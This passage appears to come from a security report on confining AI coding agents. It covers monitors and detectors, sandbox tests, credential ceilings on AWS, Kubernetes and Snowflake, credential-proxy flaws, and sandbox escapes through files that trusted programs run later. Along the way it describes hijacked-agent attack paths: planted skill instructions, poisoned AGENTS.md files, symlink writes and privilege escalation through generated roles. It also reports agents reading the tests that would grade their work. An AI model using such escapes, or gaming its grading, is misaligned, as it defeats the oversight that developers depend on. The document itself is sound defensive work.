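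*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested STIDE and several other detectors against attacks that corrupted the files holding an agent's own memory, instructions or settings. These attacks are a hard case for detectors because agents often have good reason to change these files. The detectors that needed training learned from 176 clean runs, and the researchers measured false alarms on 60 others.

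| Detector | What it examines | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Whether files have changed | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match written rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Sequences of six system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | A graph of programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Decision tree | Writes to the agent's own files | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

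Totals are smaller where a method could not give a verdict on every run. The decision tree has the fewest false alarms, but it could judge only 23 of the 55 attacks, so it caught about 27% of them overall. STIDE's perfect detection is worthless here because it raised an alarm on nearly every run. AIDE and Falco gave false alarms only when the agent had legitimately changed its own files. STIDE also flagged 26 of the 28 clean runs without such changes, which suggests that ordinary agent work kept producing sequences it had not seen.

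In 21 attacks and 21 matching clean runs, Chen and colleagues could always identify the changed file and trace the change to the agent. Those facts looked the same in both groups, so they did not distinguish the attacks from the clean runs.

Detectors can also confuse one program with another. *ProvAgent* (2026) profiles each kind of program and looks for behaviour that does not fit. Most of its false alarms came from programs with similar system calls, such as `mv`, which moves files, and `sleep`, which only waits.

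#### Rules, training and unfamiliar agents

Falco's results vary greatly with its rules. Bühler and colleagues replaced its standard rules with their four classes and tested them on five tasks, each with a skill that carried a different attack. The agent followed the malicious instruction in 18 of 25 runs, and the rules caught 14 of those. The rules raised no alerts in the 7 runs where the agent did not carry out the attack, or in 25 further runs without the instruction.

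All four misses came from one attack, in which the script added an outside server to the project's Git settings. The change stayed inside the workspace and sent no data, so no rule matched. It would become harmful only when somebody pushed code to that server. A rule could flag new servers in tasks that have no reason to add one.

No false alarms in 32 runs is encouraging, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. Even a low rate matters when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand is hostile, a detector that catches every attack but also flags 5% of clean runs would raise about 50 false alarms for each real attack.

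Falco's default rules did much worse in tests by King and colleagues, who recorded 4,047 agent sessions covering 17 kinds of threat. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen hostile session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5, and Falco's defaults scored about 0.57. The defaults were written for servers, where an unexpected shell is unusual, but agents start shells all the time.

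Trained detectors did considerably better. On attack families left out of training, XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, scored 0.750 using system calls alone, and a small language model trained for the task scored 0.922. Adding the agent's messages and tool descriptions raised XGBoost's score to 0.850 but did not improve the language model's.

The two sources of evidence often complement each other. When a tampered tool secretly copied credentials into a log file, system calls gave an average score of 0.976 across the detectors and the agent's messages gave 0.586. When an attacker planted a misleading reference in retrieved text, the messages scored 0.906 and the system calls 0.703, since such an attack may change only what the agent writes. (These two comparisons come from tests on familiar kinds of attack.)

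A baseline can also reflect behaviour specific to one agent. When King and colleagues moved their detectors to a different model and agent program, most still worked, but one detector's score fell to 0.662. They traced the drop to a count of files in the temporary directory. The original agent always wrote some there, while the new one often wrote none.

Even the same agent behaves differently when it repeats a task. Bühler and colleagues ran each of 77 ordinary tasks three times and compared the commands, files and servers used, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated runs of one task averaged 0.60, compared with 0.30 for groups that mixed in another task. The difference is enough to tell most tasks apart, but a monitor that expected an exact match would constantly raise false alarms.

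Comparing runs is still useful for finding odd behaviour that no attacker caused. Bühler and colleagues looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which every run passed its tests. In 16 of them, at least one run did something unrelated to the task, and six of those 16 involved reading the tests that would grade the work.

For generated code, I expect written rules about files and servers to be more dependable than a general baseline, at least where the ceiling already defines what the job may touch. Baselines, like mined policies, are better suited to the stable parts of the job, but they can also help choose which sessions a person should read.

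### SandboxEval

Rules and baselines depend on the sandbox being set up as its owner intended. In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) check the setup by running code inside the sandbox that attempts a range of unwanted actions and recording which ones work. They wrote 51 short Python tests by hand and ran them on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems that has to run code from untrusted models.

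Dyff's sandbox already ran each job in its own container, under an ordinary user account, with gVisor, resource limits and almost no network access.

| What the tests attempted | Tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read system details | 10 | Seven kinds readable, including environment variables |
| Explore directories and file details | 9 | Readable, within the container |
| Change files, contents and permissions | 17 | Writing possible only in `/proc` and `/tmp` |
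| Contact the outside world | 8 | All denied |
| Dangerous operations, such as gaining root access or shutting down | 7 | All denied |

The most useful finding concerned environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits when it starts. Some of them contained keys and network addresses, so the team reviewed whether the container needed them. The launcher had given the code more than anyone had considered, although no enforcement mechanism had failed.

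When the researchers ran the same tests on a laptop with no sandbox, every form of outside communication succeeded, and so did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine. The results are roughly what one would expect, but they are a concrete list of what generated code can do on such a laptop.

Rabin and colleagues counted a test as "denied" if it did not produce the expected result, so a test that failed for some other reason could look like a successful block. They also avoided most of the destructive actions and tested for a sign that those actions were possible, such as write access to a file. The suite covers one platform and one programming language, and its tests, unlike a capable attacker, do not adapt when something stops them.

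They had hoped that language models could write the tests. Three small Code Llama models produced at least one valid version of every test, but on average only 16% of their output was valid Python as generated, and much of the rest needed repair before it would run. These models were already old when the paper appeared, so a current model would probably do much better.

Later work has moved from fixed tests towards active attackers. SandboxEscapeBench gives a model a container with a deliberate weakness and measures whether it can get out. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), capable models can find and exploit such weaknesses. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), which compares the software that sandboxes are built on, calls SandboxEval the closest earlier example of a sandbox test suite and notes that SandboxEscapeBench does not yet cover gVisor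 or Firecracker. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which presents a test kit for small coding agents, describes attacks by independent checkers on the program that runs the agents and reports what its containment checks missed.

A suite like SandboxEval could test the monitor as well as the sandbox if the owner checked the log for a matching entry after each forbidden action. Chen and colleagues did a small version of this before their experiments, performing 16 combinations of file operation and target and confirming that their monitors had recorded them all.

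### Checking effects against a specification

A ceiling limits the kinds of action a program may perform, but this does not solve the problem in line 10 of the invented log. In *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026) propose a stricter check of whether the action is the one that was requested. They assume that the generator is hostile and that its code may misreport everything it does.

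Their example is a disk driver, the program that turns the kernel's requests into commands for a disk. A model writes the driver and may rewrite it for each machine. In the proposed design, the driver never touches the disk. It only suggests commands, and a fixed, trusted program called the *mediator* carries them out:

1. The kernel asks to write eight blocks of data, starting at block 100. The mediator keeps this request and passes it to the driver.
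2. The driver asks which places in the disk's queue are free. The mediator answers and issues a single-use token tied to this request and to the state the driver has just seen.
3. The driver proposes a command and returns the token.
4. The mediator checks the token and compares the command with its own copy of the request. The operation, location, length and source of the data must all match. The driver may choose only the place in the queue.
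5. If everything matches, the mediator performs the write and records what the disk reports. Otherwise it refuses, and nothing reaches the disk.

Suppose the kernel requests a write to block 100, but the driver proposes writing to block 200. An ordinary permission check would probably allow this, since block 200 exists and the driver may write to the disk. The mediator rejects the write because it doesn't match the kernel's request. Testing the driver beforehand might not reveal the fault, because hostile code can work correctly until it reaches a case that no test covers.

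The mediator also works when a driver is regenerated, because it checks every version against the same specification, whereas a mathematical proof that one version is correct does not cover the next.

Hu and colleagues list six conditions for this to work:

- *Legibility*: each effect identifies the operation it belongs to.
- *Observable inputs*: the mediator can see everything the specification refers to, such as who made the request.
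- *Correlatability*: the mediator can tell which effects belong to which request, and in what order, even when several run at once.
- *Completeness*: no effect can avoid the mediator.
- *Known outcomes*: the specification lists every result that an operation can return.
- *Explicit durability*: the program must ask for data to survive a crash, so that the mediator can check that it will.

Disk commands can meet these conditions, but the raw block writes beneath a file system do not. One such write might be part of creating or deleting a folder, or of damaging the disk, and the mediator could not distinguish these cases without rebuilding much of the file system. Hu and colleagues conclude that the check belongs at the level where the specification is written.

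System calls are a poor place to judge an agent's intentions. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a test, and the kernel receives a call to write to `src/keys.py`. No specification connects that call to the request, and writing one precise enough to rule out a false signing key would require already knowing the correct repair. Effect checking looks more promising for narrow jobs with a definite request, such as refunding order 123 or deleting one named backup.

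The proposal also assumes that the specification is correct, and the mediator would enforce any mistake in it. A hostile driver could still fail to work, use the slowest permitted option or leak information through timing. Hu and colleagues present the design in a position paper, with no working system or measurements, so its overhead is unknown.

### Responding to an alert

The monitor, or the software around it, can respond to a suspicious call by denying it, stopping the job, tightening the limits or asking a person. The best choice depends on how reliable the signal is and how much harm a mistake would do.

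*Denying* the call should be the default response to anything outside the ceiling, and the kernel does this without waiting for a monitor. The Git settings call in line 3 of the invented log needs no further response. Denial alone is not enough for line 7, because a hijacked script can try something else.

Stopping the job makes sense when an innocent explanation is very unlikely, as when a program tries to read a private key and then connects to an unknown server. The software should end every process in the sandbox, keep the log, and treat any changes the agent has already made as untrusted. If the agent continues the same conversation, any planted instruction may still be in its context. Stopping a job over a false alarm is disruptive, so a detector that flags 5% of clean runs should not be able to trigger it alone.

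*Tightening* is a good response to uncertain signals. When a script starts an unfamiliar program from a temporary directory, as in line 5, the supervisor could withdraw network access and let the job continue. An honest program that does not need the network is unaffected. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock supports this through a small function that the owner writes. The function receives events as they happen and can allow a call, refuse it, allow it but flag it for later review, or reduce the program's access for the rest of the run.

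*Asking* a person suits cases where the ceiling itself may be wrong, such as the local database in line 6. The question should name the program and the target. A language model could sort the alerts first, but Bühler and colleagues warn that text planted in a tool's output can mislead a model that reviews the agent's record. Such a model can safely raise an alert's priority, but it should not be allowed to dismiss the alert or grant access.

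Timing limits all of these responses. The detectors that King and colleagues tested examine a session after it has ended. By then, the owner can cancel exposed credentials and discard the agent's changes, but cannot retrieve uploaded data. Irreversible actions must therefore be blocked in advance, and later detection is more useful for reversible damage.

Undoing damage requires a backup that the agent cannot reach. Chen and colleagues tested backups in two places, one protected from the agent and one under the agent's account. Both could reverse ordinary corruption, but only the protected copy survived when the attack also destroyed every backup within reach. Restoring that copy also removed a legitimate change made after the backup, and somebody still had to decide which copy predated the attack.

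## Ceilings on credentials and cloud roles

A local sandbox cannot limit what a script does with a valid token on another machine. When a script sends a cloud provider a request to delete a database, the provider checks only that the token is valid and that its owner may delete the database. The provider cannot detect that a planted instruction led to the request, or that the script's sandbox allows writing to only one folder.

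Daytona (2026), a sandbox provider, disclosed a flaw in April that could expose a login credential to code inside a sandbox. The credential had all the permissions of the account that had launched the sandbox, so anyone who obtained it could have read and changed files in the organisation's other sandboxes without breaking out of the first one. Daytona's audit logs would have recorded this as ordinary activity because the requests would have been valid. Daytona fixed the flaw in under five hours by removing the credential at a proxy before it reached the sandbox.

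A ceiling on a token has to be enforced by the service that accepts the token, or by a trusted component that every request must pass through.

### Permission boundaries on AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) attaches permissions to *roles*, which are identities that a person or program can take on temporarily. Each role has policies that list what it may do. An administrator can also attach a *permission boundary*, a separate policy that sets the most the role's own policies can grant. In the ordinary case, AWS allows a request only if both sides allow it:

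effective rights = policy ∩ boundary

A role's boundary limits its policy in the same way as the clamp in Zhang and Zhang's model. If the policy allows everything but the boundary covers only one storage bucket, the role can use only that bucket. The boundary grants nothing by itself, so a role with a broad boundary and no policy normally has no access.

There are some exceptions:

- *Policies attached to resources.* A storage bucket can have its own policy saying who may use it. If that policy names an individual user account, or one particular session of a role, in the same AWS account, the grant works even if the boundary leaves it out. If the policy names the role as a whole, the boundary still applies.
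- *Service-linked roles.* AWS services use these roles for their own work, and customers cannot put boundaries on them.
- *Switching roles.* When a program takes on a second role, AWS applies the second role's policy and boundary, and the first role's no longer count.

Resource policies matter most for generated code, because files that set up cloud resources often contain them. A hijacked generator that is allowed to edit a bucket's policy could grant access that the boundary was meant to block. Administrators can prevent this with an explicit denial, which in AWS overrides any grant. A boundary should name the most sensitive resources and deny access to them, instead of just leaving them off the list of what it allows.

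### A generated administrator role

Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a Terraform file for a nightly report job. The job needs a role that can read one bucket and write to another, but the generated file gives the new role AWS's ready-made administrator policy, which allows everything. The model might have followed a planted instruction or copied a common example. Terraform applies the file using the agent's own cloud role, `builder`, which has permission to create roles because jobs like this one need them.

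| Set-up | What happens to the new role |
|---|---|
| No boundary | AWS creates it with full administrator rights |
| Boundary on `builder` only | AWS still creates it with full administrator rights, if the boundary lets `builder` create roles and attach policies |
| Boundary on `builder`, and every role it creates must carry the same boundary | AWS refuses to create it without the boundary; with the boundary, its administrator policy works only inside that limit |

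Without a boundary, anything that runs under the new role has administrator access, even though `builder` does not. AWS does not compare a new role's permissions with those of its creator, so permission to create roles and attach any policy to them is nearly as powerful as administrator access.

A boundary on `builder` alone changes little. It limits the requests that `builder` makes, but it has to let `builder` create roles, and a new role does not inherit the boundary. Banning role creation altogether would be safe, but the agent could no longer set up the report.

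In the third set-up, the boundary allows `builder` to create a role only if the role carries that same boundary, a kind of condition AWS supports. The generated file fails at first because it doesn't specify a boundary. If the agent adds the boundary and tries again, the new role can do only what the boundary allows, even though the file grants it everything.

The condition has to be in the boundary as well as in `builder`'s own policy, so that it applies to every later generation of roles. Otherwise, the new role would have an administrator policy and a boundary that allowed unconditional role creation, and it could create a third role with no boundary.

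The boundary must also stop `builder`, and any role it creates, from removing a boundary, editing the boundary policy, or adding permissions to existing roles that have no boundary. It must keep them from assuming a more powerful existing role or assigning one to the report job. This last restriction is easy to forget, but without it a generated file could use an administrator role that already exists in the account.

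Even with all of this in place, the new role can have more access than `builder`. Suppose the boundary allows access to the payroll bucket because another job needs it, but `builder`'s own policy does not. The agent cannot read the bucket directly, but it can create a role that can. In the formal model's terms, the boundary keeps every role below the ceiling C but does not enforce attenuation. Whoever writes the boundary should therefore assume that the generator can obtain any access the boundary allows. One improvement is to require the roles that `builder` creates to have a separate, narrower boundary that excludes permission to manage roles.

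AWS customers can also limit a whole account with *service control policies*. These cover new roles automatically, so the generator does not have to attach anything. They do not restrict service-linked roles or an organisation's main management account. An organisation could give agents a separate account with such a policy and no production data, where an unwanted administrator role would do much less harm.

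### Kubernetes and the creator's own rights

Kubernetes takes an approach closer to attenuation. When someone creates or changes a role, the server checks that they already hold every permission in it, over at least as wide an area. An agent that can manage programs in one *namespace* (a named section of a cluster) cannot create a role that allows reading passwords there unless it can read them itself. It also cannot turn permissions for one namespace into permissions for the whole cluster.

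The same check covers *role bindings*, which assign roles to accounts. Otherwise, an agent could assign itself the built-in `cluster-admin` role without changing any role definitions.

In the administrator-role case, Kubernetes would reject the generated file without anyone setting up a boundary first. This is a safer default than AWS's because it protects administrators who forget about the problem. But an agent can still grant any access it has, including to an account that somebody else controls. The server also checks only when someone writes the role or binding, so if an administrator later reduces the agent's access, the roles the agent created keep theirs.

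Administrators can switch off the protection for particular accounts. The `escalate` permission lets an account create roles stronger than its own, and `bind` lets it assign them. A policy that allows every operation on roles, written as `*`, includes both permissions. A model that uses `*` to avoid permission errors could therefore switch off the protection without naming either one.

A generated manifest can also give a program more access without changing any roles. Programs in Kubernetes run under *service accounts*, and anyone who can start a program in a namespace can generally choose any service account there. If the namespace contains a more powerful account, the agent can run its code under that account. The role check doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when someone creates or assigns a role. Agents should therefore have their own namespaces, without powerful service accounts.

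### Snowflake's Restricted Session Scope

Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* describes a feature of the company's data platform that it calls a "privilege ceiling". By default, an agent working for a Snowflake user has all of that user's privileges, which may include writing to production databases. A Restricted Session Scope lists the operations an agent may perform and where it may perform them. The agent can do only what both the list and the user's own privileges allow, so the scope can never add access.

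In one of Snowflake's examples, agents can read any data the user can, but write only to a shared test database and the user's personal database. The example also blocks three powerful administrative roles for agents. The user keeps full access when no agent is active, so the company doesn't have to create a second set of roles.

An agent cannot change or remove the scope from within its session. An administrator can edit it from a session that the scope does not govern, and the change applies from the next request, even in open sessions. Administrators can therefore tighten the limits during an incident without waiting for sessions to end. The scope still counts as a privilege ceiling because only someone outside the generator can change it.

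Some of the exceptions resemble older problems:

- *Procedures with their owner's rights.* Some programs stored in Snowflake run with the rights of whoever owns them, much like setuid programs on Unix. An agent with read-only access that may call one of these could still cause it to change data.
- *Inherited roles.* Blocking a role stops the agent from activating it, but the agent keeps any privileges that its main role inherits from the blocked one.
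- *Replacement of the account-wide scope.* A policy for an individual user replaces the policy for the whole account, and Snowflake does not combine them. A generous individual policy can therefore cancel a strict general one.
- *Recognition of agents.* A scope set by an administrator's session policy applies only when Snowflake registers that an agent is active. A scope attached to an access token applies to every session the token opens.

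The exception for stored procedures affects Snowflake's own example, which lets agents run them throughout the account. An agent can only read production data directly, but it can presumably change that data by running a procedure that its owner wrote for that purpose. For this reason, the read-only scope that Snowflake suggests as a cautious starting point for agents excludes stored procedures.

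For generated code, a scope attached to the token seems safest. If a script opened its own database connection, the limit would not depend on Snowflake identifying the script as part of an agent.

### Checks before deployment

Service ceilings limit the damage a generated file can do, but they are usually much broader than one job needs. A check before deployment can be more precise. Terraform first produces a *plan*, which lists the changes it intends to make, and a separate program can compare the plan with written rules. For the nightly report, the rules might require that:

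- every new role carries the boundary
- no role has a policy that allows all operations
- the plan does not alter the boundary or any existing role
- the plan creates only the kinds of resource that a report job uses

The second rule would catch the administrator policy even if the new role had the right boundary. This is useful because a role that can do everything inside the boundary still has far more access than a report needs. Since models often write policies that are too broad, the rule would probably catch more mistakes than attacks.

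AWS offers a check that uses logic, rather than a search for suspicious words, to determine whether a changed policy allows anything that a reference policy does not. Progent's solver makes a similar comparison for tool calls. An organisation could write a reference policy for report jobs and reject any generated policy that exceeds it.

A check works as a ceiling only if every request to the cloud has to pass it. If the agent holds a token that can create roles, a hijacked script can bypass Terraform and send the request directly. A better arrangement is for the agent to submit files to a separate deployment system that holds the token. That system then acts on instructions a model wrote, which makes it a potential confused deputy, so its own role needs a boundary too.

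Making the plan can also be risky, because Terraform may run programs named in the generated file while it works out the changes, before any rule has been checked. This step should therefore run in a sandbox with read-only credentials. The deployment system should also save the plan it checked and apply that exact plan. If it makes a new one, the agent could change the file after the check, which would be another check-to-use race.

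Kubernetes can apply similar rules inside its own server just before it stores a new object, in a step called *admission control*. Generated files and direct requests both go through this step, so a script cannot avoid the rules by skipping the deployment system.

### Short-lived tokens

A credential that expires soon gives a thief less time to use it. When a program takes on an AWS role, it receives a temporary credential that lasts between 15 minutes and 12 hours. The program requesting the credential can also attach a *session policy* that narrows the role's rights for that session. For the nightly report, the deployment system could request 15 minutes of access limited to the resources in the plan.

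Whether 15 minutes is short enough depends on how the key leaks. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 container images containing decoy keys, without advertising them. Among the first 100 images, strangers had used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes. Even the shortest AWS session would have given bots time to use most of the keys at least once. Generated code could plausibly leak a key the same way, since a build file only has to copy one wrong file into an image.

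Expiry would have helped much more with the decoy OpenAI and Anthropic keys. Bots tested these early and then mostly left them alone. Somebody emptied the OpenAI account about a month after the last image went up, and the Anthropic keys were drained in a single day after an update on day 8. Narrow permissions also helped. Nobody tried to spend money with the second-round AI keys that had restricted permissions.

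A short-lived token can also create access that outlasts it. A script with 15 minutes of permission to create roles could leave behind a role, a permanent key or a scheduled job. Expiry is therefore a weak limit on any token that can manage access, and such tokens need a boundary even if they last only minutes.

In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock proposes a design from Cloudflare that ties each credential to one task. An owner writes a template for each kind of task, such as reading three tables and posting to one channel. When a task starts, the system computes its ceiling by taking the overlap of the template, the user's authority and the agent's own authority, then applying any rules the data's owner has set. Renewing a credential cannot raise the ceiling, restore a permission the system has removed, or extend the task beyond its maximum length.

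The design also binds each token to a secret key that the agent's software holds and the model never receives. A stolen token is useless without that key. The standard binding method covers only the request's type and address, not its contents, so the software must keep a fixed copy of the whole request, check it, and send that exact copy. Binding also doesn't stop a hijacked agent from sending harmful requests through the software in the normal way.

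Silverlock's reference architecture lets permissions shrink during a task but never grow back. In one example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers. When it reads protected data, it loses its connections to the processor and to vendor support but can still post a summary to the finance team. The system withholds the data until every enforcement point has confirmed the tighter limits, and blocks the response if any fails to confirm. This resembles Parkinson and colleagues' ban on dangerous combinations, although here an owner decides in advance which permissions each event removes. Tight rules would also block some legitimate work.

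### Proxies that attach the key

Another precaution is to keep the key out of the sandbox and have a proxy add it to each request, as Cloudflare's system of isolates does. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes how this works for encrypted traffic. The proxy matches the destination against its policy, decrypts the agent's request using a certificate that belongs to the sandbox, and inserts the key. The key never appears in the agent's memory, environment variables or tool output.

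Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, uses the same approach. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the real key stays on the developer's machine, and code inside the sandbox normally gets only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. A hijacked script therefore cannot save the real key for later or print it into the agent's context, and the placeholder is useless if stolen.

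The script can still use the key while it is running. Docker suggests using the token from the developer's existing GitHub login for GitHub access. The proxy adds that token to the script's requests to GitHub, so the script can delete a repository if the token permits it. Docker also forwards the developer's SSH agent, a program that holds SSH keys and signs with them on request. Code in the sandbox cannot copy those keys, but it can request signatures.

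A proxy therefore protects a key from theft but does not reduce what the key can do. Reducing that requires a narrower token, or a proxy that checks each operation as well as the destination. For the failing-test job, a developer could create a GitHub token with read-only access to one repository and have the proxy attach it.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A proxy that holds many keys has broad authority of its own, and a flaw in Docker Sandboxes showed the danger of not limiting how it uses that authority. Peyton Kennedy disclosed the flaw in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* on 30 November 2026, and Docker released a fix the same day.

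The flaw involved *kits*, which are packaged configurations for agents. A kit from an outside developer lists the services it needs and the servers that should receive the keys. The first time a developer runs the kit, Docker asks for approval and records the approved servers. According to Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the product did not enforce this record when the proxy inserted a key. If a later version of the kit named a different server, the proxy could send the developer's real key there.

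On later runs, the software checked only whether the developer had approved the service, not whether the destination was the approved one, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*. To apply the clamp, the proxy should have used only servers that the kit proposed and the developer had approved. Instead, one approval for a service let the kit choose any server.

Before the fix, Docker's documentation described the approval as "only an approval record" and noted that the kit's own rules still limited which requests could carry a key. But the kit's author wrote those rules and could change them in an update. A limit isn't a ceiling if the party it restricts can rewrite it, as with the coding agent Amp, which could edit its own list of approved commands.

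The generated code did not need to escape the microVM or see the key. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the security logs did not show that the proxy had added a key, so the request looked legitimate. A proxy should log which key it attached and where it sent that key, but not the key itself.

The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, in versions from 0.43.0 until it was fixed in 0.55.0. The entry that Intruder reproduces gives it a medium severity score of 5.6 out of 10. An attack could work only if the developer had already approved the service and then ran the altered kit. PCQuest reports that the researchers demonstrated the flaw with a test key and did not confirm widespread exploitation.

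In the fixed version, the proxy sends keys only to approved destinations, with separate approvals for API keys and OAuth logins. It treats an approval that lists no destinations as no approval, which is a fail-safe default. Docker (2026) had made a similar change on 3 November, when version 0.51.0 stopped inserting custom secrets that had no listed destination.

These checks are easy to get wrong. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists two other flaws in the same product's handling of credentials, both published in October 2026. In one, the proxy used a case-sensitive comparison of server names when deciding whether to hide a login token, although internet addresses ignore case. Code in the sandbox could therefore receive the real token if the user completed a login. In the other, untrusted code could add its own credential beside the one the proxy inserted. Some services might then have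 handled the request under an attacker's account, exposing the data in the request.

A credential proxy needs a ceiling for each key that limits which sandbox may use it, which servers may receive it and, where possible, which operations it allows. Neither the kit nor the generated code should be able to edit these limits, and the proxy should check them on every request. PCQuest also advises developers to use narrowly scoped keys. If a proxy sends such a key to the wrong server, an attacker who obtains it can access one repository instead of everything the developer owns.

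## Generated files that run later with more privilege

A sandbox limits the process that writes a file, but the file later runs with the privileges of whatever program executes it. Suppose the agent in the failing-test case finishes its repair without escaping its sandbox. The project folder still contains the files it wrote. When the developer opens the folder, the editor may run some of them with the full rights of the developer's account.

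Lampson's rule was that any untrusted program called by a confined program must also be confined. Writing a file that another program will run is in effect a delayed call, but an ordinary sandbox does not apply the rule to it. Zhang and Zhang's proof does not cover this case either, because it assumes that every protected effect passes through the monitor, and an editor that the developer starts the next morning is not connected to the agent's monitor.

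Suppose that programs r₁, r₂ and so on will later act on files the agent may write, and let A(r) be the authority of program r. The real upper limit on what the agent can bring about is then

C ∪ A(r₁) ∪ A(r₂) ∪ …

where ∪ combines sets. The ceiling C is the true limit only if all of these programs also run inside C, or if something keeps generated files away from the ones that don't.

### Files that other programs obey

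| Kind of file | What acts on it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Editor tasks and project settings | The editor | When the developer opens the folder |
| Hooks and settings in a code repository | The version-control program | During a later, ordinary command |
| A project's own copy of the Python interpreter | The editor's Python extension | When it looks for interpreters |
| Agent hooks, skills and tool-server settings | A coding agent's software, often outside its sandbox | At start-up or on a set event |
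| Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` | Another agent session | When it reads the file |
| Tests and build files | The developer or a build server | At the next build |
| Build-server workflows | The build server, sometimes with deployment credentials | After somebody uploads the change |
| Terminal start-up files and scheduled jobs | The terminal or the system's scheduler | At the next login or set time |

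Generated role definitions belong in the same family, since a deployment system applies them with its own cloud role.

The delay can be long, and the program that acts on the file may have no connection to the agent. In one demonstration in *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the system's scheduler ran a script an hour after an agent wrote it, when the agent's process had already ended. In another, one agent session added an instruction to `AGENTS.md`, and a separate session later read it and ran a harmless command that its user had not requested. NVIDIA points out that a poisoned hook configuration in a shared repository can also affect everyone who clones it.

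Tests and build files are the hardest to protect because changing them is often part of the agent's job. An agent that couldn't edit tests would be unable to do much of its work, whereas a ban on editing hooks would rarely inconvenience developers.

### The disclosures of July 2026

Two security companies disclosed flaws of this general kind in July 2026. Pillar Security's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported that the agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity could escape their sandboxes, nearly always by writing something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or relied on. Wiz's *GhostApproval* described six coding assistants that could write to files outside the project by following a *symbolic link* (a file that only points to another file) in a malicious repository. In several cases, the approval prompt showed only the link's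 name.

The makers disagreed about whether these were flaws. Cursor and OpenAI fixed the problems Pillar found in their products. Google classed two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity, arguing that an attack would need social engineering or a user who trusts a malicious repository. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, citing another outlet, reported that Google did not patch them. Google did fix the flaw Wiz reported, as did Amazon and Cursor, although it also depends on a malicious repository. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged Wiz's report but had announced no fix when Wiz published.

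Anthropic told Wiz that the problem was outside Claude Code's threat model, because the user had confirmed trust in the folder and then approved the edit. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reported that Anthropic added a warning about such links around the time Wiz revealed its findings. Anthropic says the warning shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, in its findings, so the warning may not have covered the case it tested. ITPro also noted that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

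Anthropic's argument is reasonable for harm that the project could have caused without an agent, such as when a developer runs a hostile build file by hand. The argument is weaker when the prompt misdescribes the edit, because the user has then agreed to something else. Trusting a folder at the start of a session also cannot cover files that the agent adds later, after reading a hostile web page. If the ceiling was "this project", a write outside the project breaks it even if the developer trusted the folder.

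### Names and objects

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many of these exploits to a single cause. A check approves a *name*, such as a path or a command, and a later step turns that name into an *object*, such as the file that the kernel actually opens. An attacker succeeds by making the name look harmless while the object is not. Commey finds this gap in five places:

| What the check examines | What takes effect | How they can differ |
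|---|---|---|
| A file's path | The file that the kernel opens | The path is a link, or a second name for a protected file |
| A command's name | Everything the full command does | An option makes a read-only command write a file |
| A repository | Programs that its settings start | The settings came with a hostile project |
| The location of a new file | What another tool later makes of it | The tool recognises the file by its contents, whatever the folder is called |
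| An approval | The request that finally runs | The agent reuses the approval, or changes what it refers to |

The check-to-use race in system calls is an older example of the same gap. Coding agents make the gap worse because a hijacked agent can create misleading names on demand, then get a more privileged program to act on them.

### Zero-Trust Agent Cells

Commey's remedy is Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), a system that authorises the object a request will use and then uses only that object. The threat model assumes that the attacker controls the language model, the agent's software and any code they write, and may have filled the project with hostile files before the session began.

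The agent therefore runs in a *cell*, a kernel sandbox that confines the agent's own process as well as its commands. The cell cannot read the contents of its own project, open a network connection or start another program. It can only send requests to a *broker*, a trusted program that acts on its behalf. Suppose a hijacked agent asks to edit `notes.json`, which is really a link to a file of editor tasks. The broker handles the request in six stages:

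1. *Authenticate.* The broker checks the request's signature to confirm which cell sent it, and rejects copies of earlier requests.
2. *Resolve.* It follows the link and finds that the target is the editor's task file.
3. *Decide.* It compares the real target with its rules, which can allow a request, deny it or hold it for a person. Writing editor tasks requires a person's approval.
4. *Gate.* The reviewer sees a request to write the task file, with no mention of `notes.json` as the target.
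5. *Execute.* If the reviewer agrees, the broker walks to the file one folder at a time and refuses to follow any link on the way. When it reads a file, it also confirms that it has reached the same file it checked.
6. *Record.* It signs a log entry before the action and another afterwards. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so later tampering is detectable.

The default policy has 26 path rules. Some cover files that probably contain credentials, and others cover files that tools will run or follow. A few tools recognise a folder by its contents, so a rule that names the usual folder would miss a renamed copy. For those tools, the rules name the file that causes the tool to use the folder.

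#### One policy in two places

The broker cannot check every file access, because a test runner opens files directly. If scripts followed looser rules than the agent's own requests, a hijacked agent could write a script to do whatever the broker had refused. ZTAC prevents this by translating the broker's path rules into a Seatbelt profile for every program the broker starts.

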